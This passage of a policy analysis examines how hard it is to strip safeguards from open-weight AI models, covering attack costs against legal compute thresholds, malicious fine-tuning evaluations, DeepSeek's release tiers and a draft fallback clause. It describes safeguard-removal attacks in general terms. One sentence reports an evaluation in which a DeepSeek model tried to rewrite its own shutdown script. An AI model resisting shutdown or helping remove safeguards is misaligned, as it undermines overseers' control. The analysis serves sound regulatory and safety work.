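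A k of 1.8 appears to meet the highest requirement at 700 billion parameters only because the table starts from a $200 attack. Undoing suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model cost less than one cent, and extending their trend to 700 billion parameters gives a cost of about $900. That figure is a guess, since it extrapolates across a nearly 700-fold increase in size from two models and a test of medical text. A developer would learn more by measuring k on several sizes of its own model before training the largest.

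### The gap between demonstrated resistance and legal thresholds

The attack that O'Brien and colleagues reported their filtered models withstood used about 1.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Existing and proposed laws use much larger amounts to decide when a modifier becomes responsible:

- a third of 10²³, the European fallback for ordinary general-purpose models, is about 2,700 times as much;
- a third of 10²⁵, the fallback for models with systemic risk, is about 270,000 times as much;
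- 3 × 10²⁵, the fine-tuning threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, is about 2.4 million times as much.

If the original developer had to guarantee its safeguards all the way to these thresholds, no published method would come close.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering because it measures an attack on a small model against thresholds written for large ones. The filtered models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the lowest European threshold. A third of that is about 600 times the compute used in the attack. If k is 1, the same attack on a model 100 times the size would use 100 times the compute, and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 2,700 times the attack's compute instead of 270,000 times.

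That attack failed, so re-training the model may actually take more compute. It probably wouldn't take several thousand times more, since Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got the same model past an easier test in far fewer steps.

A requirement based on the attacker's budget can be much lower than the legal thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $27,400 buys about 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of the legal threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP. An attacker who used chips as inefficiently as the $200 estimate implies would get only 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same money. A law that converts a budget into FLOP should use the lower price per FLOP, because an attacker can improve their software to use chips more efficiently without touching the safeguard.

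Restricting fine-tuning could in principle lower the requirement. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, or about $70,000 of computing at 2024 prices. If the ban worked, a safeguard would need to hold only up to that amount. But the ban would be hard to enforce. Rahman calculates that someone with $1.6 million of hardware, split between two clusters too small to require registration under the proposal, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. A fine-tuning run just over the 10²³ limit would be about a tenth as large, and so easier to hide.

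### When attackers can use another model

All of these calculations assume that the attacker has to undo this particular safeguard. If an equally capable model is available without it, the attacker only has to pay for preparing that model. For example, an attacker could spend $5 instead of the $740,000 needed to undo one developer's safeguard if a rival published a model that was just as good at biology and whose trained refusals anyone could remove for $5.

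Such alternatives arrive quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months, using both Epoch AI's index and its own fit to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

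An excellent safeguard on Ergo would therefore do little against an attacker who could use Kimi instead, unless Kimi's safeguards were about as hard to undo. However, the lags were measured with general tests. A model can match another in mathematics and programming and still know much less about viruses, so a regulator would have to compare the models on the ability the safeguard blocks.

The lag also limits how long a safeguard is useful. If an equally capable model without safeguards appears after four months, the safeguard is useful for only those four months, whatever figure the statute requires. Even if the cost of an attack falls 4.2-fold a year, a safeguard that initially costs about $16,000 to break would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for that long. A developer required to reach $740,000 would have spent a great deal on protection that attackers could avoid by using the other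 model.

One country can't solve this alone. Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Chinese companies are still publishing weights, while Meta has kept its most capable model proprietary. An American duty would not change the Chinese models. A European duty would apply to foreign models placed on the European market, but their weights could remain available elsewhere.

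Governments still have reason to act, because every unprotected release stays available and makes later safeguards at the same level of ability less useful. The requirement is most valuable for the first downloadable model to reach a new dangerous ability, because no substitute exists yet. Drafters could apply the full figure to that model and let later developers argue for a lower figure by identifying a substitute that the regulator can test.

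### Keeping the figure current

*The Closing Window* points out that a training threshold must fall as developers become able to build dangerous models with less compute. The amount of compute that the law requires safeguards to withstand must instead rise, because attackers can buy more FLOP for the same money. Based on the hardware trend alone, the 3.9 × 10²² FLOP that matched $27,400 would have to rise to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. The increase can apply only to new releases.

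**Indexing** raises the figure automatically, using a formula written into the law. It works well for hardware progress, because anyone can look up the price of renting a chip and developers can predict the next figure. It works badly for algorithmic progress, because estimates of the annual rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Errors also compound. If a law assumes that attacks get 1.4 times cheaper each year and the true rate is 4.2, the required figure will be 27 times too low after three years.

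Pre-training loss is probably not a better index. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for safety standards, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz notes that scores from different model families are hard to compare. All three are also discussing how to pace the development of the strongest models, and loss on OpenAI's code is very weak evidence of how much it takes to teach a filtered model biology.

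With **periodic review**, legislators or officials reconsider the figure at fixed intervals. They can consider things no formula includes, such as a new kind of attack or a newly published substitute. But the figure can become outdated between reviews. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, an attack gets almost 18 times cheaper over a two-year interval.

**Delegating to an agency** allows the fastest response, if the agency acts. The European Commission has a duty to keep its 10²⁵ threshold current but has left it unchanged. SB 1047 would have set a firmer timetable of yearly revisions. An agency's discretion also needs limits, because a developer facing a ban on release will challenge a figure the agency can't explain.

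A workable law would probably combine all three. The legislature would choose the attacker's budget and the period of protection, which are political decisions. An index would track chip prices. The agency would estimate how fast attacks are improving and revise that estimate every year, or sooner if somebody demonstrates a much cheaper method. If the agency missed the deadline, a cautious default rate, such as 4.2-fold a year, would apply so that delay didn't weaken the requirement.

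Developers would also need to know early which figure applies to them, because they have to filter data before pre-training. Fixing the figure when training starts would let them know, but six months of training at 4.2-fold a year would halve the protection left at release. Drafters can correct for this by counting the period of protection from the expected release date and adding the months of training to T.

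## What to require if no safeguard reaches the figure

No published test has shown a safeguard coming close to even the lowest three-year requirement in the previous section, so an open-weight model that is dangerous without its safeguards would probably fail today. A developer whose model failed could try to show that it isn't dangerous even without safeguards, remove the dangerous ability, or keep the weights private for months or permanently. A government could also allow the release and try to control how people obtain, run and use the model.

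### Testing the model without its safeguards

If a model would be fairly harmless with no safeguards at all, it doesn't matter how easily someone can remove them. A developer can test whether this is true by removing the safeguards itself and then training the model to be as dangerous as possible.

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss and describes it in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, where it calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

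The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

A model that stays below the capability target after an attack like this would also pass the specimen clause, at least for the attacks and budget tested, so the clause wouldn't ban open weights in general. Giving the model web access makes the test more realistic, because a model trained on filtered data can look up some of what the filter removed.

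The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also favours testing after adversarial fine-tuning. It points out that auditors who can only send requests to a model and read the answers can't assess what someone could do by modifying it.

A weak test attack can make a dangerous model look harmless. Attackers may also find better training methods after the release, so a developer should leave a margin between the highest score it can get from the model and the score it considers dangerous. This approach works only for models that lack the dangerous ability. It worked for gpt-oss because the model was weaker than o3, and a developer whose model rivals the best closed ones can't count on the same result.

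OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is a reasonable way to judge what a release adds to the models people can already download, but it raises a separate problem because small gains can accumulate. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each can call its own contribution marginal, even though together they raise the best available score by 30 points. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date.

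### DeepSeek's release tiers

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models under a permissive licence. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page policy summary that set conditions for doing so in future. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now approve a model's hosted service and its downloadable weights separately.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers in each area, using the conditions that 程 (2026) lists in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

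| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
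| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The red-line analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested without guardrails. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek switches off the protections on its servers and repeats the evaluation to approximate what outsiders get when they download the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

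Press accounts of these tests don't mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's tests include it. If DeepSeek only switches off its servers' filters, the model's trained refusals could still keep the tests from revealing dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's method avoids this problem. A regulator that borrowed DeepSeek's tiers should therefore specify that "without guardrails" also means after fine-tuning.

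The tiers also depend on what competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that matches the best closed models at hacking and puts it in L3. A few months later the closed models have improved, and the same model falls into L2. Once a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek's model falls into L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, though it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reply that attackers would use the rival's model instead, and its policy requires staff to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But the company decides whether that record would ever stop an L1 release.

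A regulator would have trouble checking any of this. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's teams, and may invite outside experts.

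The policy's status is also unclear. On 4 December, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason.

### Removing the ability

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had reason to try removing a dangerous ability from its models. British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker therefore didn't need to remove the safeguards, and K3's limited skill offered more protection than they did. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 on average.

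Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the released model was still much better at hacking. Removing the material had undone about a sixth of the improvement.

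The reduction may matter more than it seems, because the filtered model fails on twice as many tasks. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each model's test score is its chance of completing any one of them. The unfiltered model would complete all five 61% of the time and the filtered one 35%. But an attacker can often retry, and with two independent attempts at each step, the filtered model would succeed 83% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model with one attempt. Retries help less if the model fails because it lacks a particular skill, since it would probably fail again.

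A score taken before any tampering doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing ability. Filtering's good record in biology may not carry over to hacking. If a law set its capability target at 80% on this test, K3.1 Pro would fail before anyone tampered with it.

Removing hacking skills also makes a model less useful to people who defend computer systems. Moonshot accepted that tradeoff, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A regulator should ask these companies for the score after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning could restore most of the lost ability.

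### Staging the release or withholding the weights

A developer can also stage the release by offering partial access first. As Casper and colleagues explain, the developer can then change its safeguards or its plans if it sees unexpected uses. While the developer hosts the model, it can verify customers' identities, look for misuse and close accounts.

The developer won't learn much about tampering unless it lets trusted testers fine-tune the model during this stage. It also needs enough time to act on the results. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and published its weights 12 days later. That is too little time to search seriously for attacks, let alone to retrain the model if testers find one.

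A delay is useful only if something else improves, because waiting doesn't make a safeguard stronger and attacks get cheaper in the meantime. For example, software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers can run a copy privately. A law that requires a staged release should therefore state what has to happen before the next stage, or developers will treat each stage as a waiting period.

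Withholding the weights entirely gives the developer the most control, though someone could still steal them. It would also prevent people with good reasons to run a model themselves, such as hospitals and researchers, from doing so. Security teams would lose a tool too. DeepSeek defends openness partly by arguing that defenders can run its models locally and build their own safety tools with them.

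Sharing the weights only with vetted organisations would preserve some of these benefits, but every recipient would have to protect the file, and a single leak would turn the restricted release into an open one.

### Controlling hosting, computing and use

A government can also leave the release alone and put obstacles elsewhere. Unlike requirements on a particular model, these obstacles remain when an attacker switches to a rival's model.

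A law could start with the websites that distribute weights, requiring them to remove copies that someone has modified to strip out safeguards. Hugging Face, the largest such site, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to figures that Gomes cites. Removal would make the modified copies harder for casual users to find, but it wouldn't affect private copies or sites in other countries, and a skilled attacker could repeat the modification.

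Companies that rent out computing power could check who runs the most capable models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these models can need millions of dollars of hardware to operate at full capacity. Few individuals own that much hardware, which means many attackers would have to rent it. A provider is more likely to notice somebody running a huge model for weeks than a fine-tuning job that lasts an afternoon. This control would not cover smaller models, because free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers.

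Gomes would go further and have chips keep verifiable records of training runs, and would limit how much computing anyone could do without such records. This would address the removal of safeguards directly. But secure chips are years from wide use, existing hardware would not be covered, and a fine-tuning job could easily fit under any limit that still allowed ordinary work.

For biological weapons, the physical steps may be easier to control than the model. If companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders properly, an attacker with excellent instructions still has to obtain the material. Hacking has no equivalent physical step, since an attacker can carry out the whole crime on a computer.

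### The dispute over restricting open weights

Critics regard a tamper-resistance requirement that nobody can meet as a ban, and they are largely right about models with dangerous abilities. The requirement would still allow a model that remains harmless after a thorough attack, so how much the law would prohibit depends heavily on where legislators set the capability target. If they set it low enough to include ordinary university biology, they would ban most useful models.

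A ban would also reduce competition. Webster observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which customers can adapt and run on their own machines. If those models disappeared from a market, a few closed providers would have more power over prices and who gets access.

Gomes argues that restrictions would hurt poorer countries most. One study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries have regions with the chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance, according to another estimate. Downloading a model is one of the few alternatives for countries without such hardware.

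This is a strong reason to protect open release in general, but a weaker one for the largest models. According to Gomes, countries with little hardware mostly download smaller versions that run on conventional servers. A law that blocked only the models with the most dangerous abilities would leave these countries many others to use. They would still fall further behind countries with access to the best models, and that disadvantage would grow if small models became dangerous enough for the law to cover.

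There is less evidence that restrictions move AI use out of sight. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past American export controls. Both cases involve people getting around restrictions on things they could already obtain. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, nobody can use them secretly unless somebody steals them. But people could still turn to open-weight models from countries with looser rules, and a regulator would have no influence over those models' safeguards.

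The main argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights. A regulator that wrongly delays a safe model can allow its release later, but it can't reverse a decision to release a dangerous one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

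That argument supports a delay better than a permanent ban. Delay also causes irreversible losses, such as research that didn't happen, so a regulator needs a reason to expect that it will know more, or that society will be better protected, by the end of the delay. The argument is also weaker once an equivalent model is available elsewhere.

Much therefore depends on China, where several leading open-weight developers are based. Webster believes that the government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far decided that the risk is acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, customers and investment. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't settled how to balance them. He thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests is more likely to change Beijing's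 policy than fear of domestic dissent, because the state already monitors China's internet closely.

### Free speech and export controls in the United States

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections.

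In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers exchange model weights too, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. A court might therefore see weights mainly as a working machine and give the government more freedom to regulate what they do.

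If courts treated weights as speech, the specimen clause would be vulnerable to challenge because it makes the developer prove that a release is acceptable. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. Drafters could reduce the risk by giving the regulator a short deadline, after which it would have to justify the restriction to a judge. A regulator that depends on the developer for its evidence would find that difficult, so independent testing before release would become more important.

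The government can also use export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

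Both sides of the dispute over open weights can use this episode. It shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded it. It also shows why a foreign hospital or ministry might not want to depend on a hosted model, since a single letter from another government cut off access. The directive was also poorly targeted, because it divided users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether they intend harm, and in practice it cut off Americans too.

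Controls on weights have to apply before publication, and they can't stop a foreign company from publishing its own model. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, since the government can restrict a physical product that few companies make. But smuggling weakens chip controls, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model while they were in force. Chip controls may slow the development of new foreign models, but they won't make the safeguards in existing ones harder to remove.

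### A fallback clause

A statute should state what happens when a model fails, so that the regulator doesn't have to choose between ignoring the requirement and improvising a ban. A short addition to the specimen clause could do this:

> A developer that cannot show this must not release the weights unless the regulator finds that a model already available for download reaches the capability target at no greater cost. The developer may meanwhile offer the model as a service that verifies its users and monitors their use, including any fine-tuning. The regulator must decide within ______ days and must justify any refusal in court if the developer objects.

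The developer could still remove the dangerous ability and apply again. The exception for existing models prevents the law from blocking a release that would give attackers nothing new, but the regulator should run its own tests to confirm that the existing model matches the new one in the specific ability at issue.

Under this exception, domestic developers could match a dangerous model that a foreign company had published but could never be the first to publish one. Legislators who consider that unfair could drop the exception, which would leave their own companies further behind, or try to persuade other governments to adopt the same rule.
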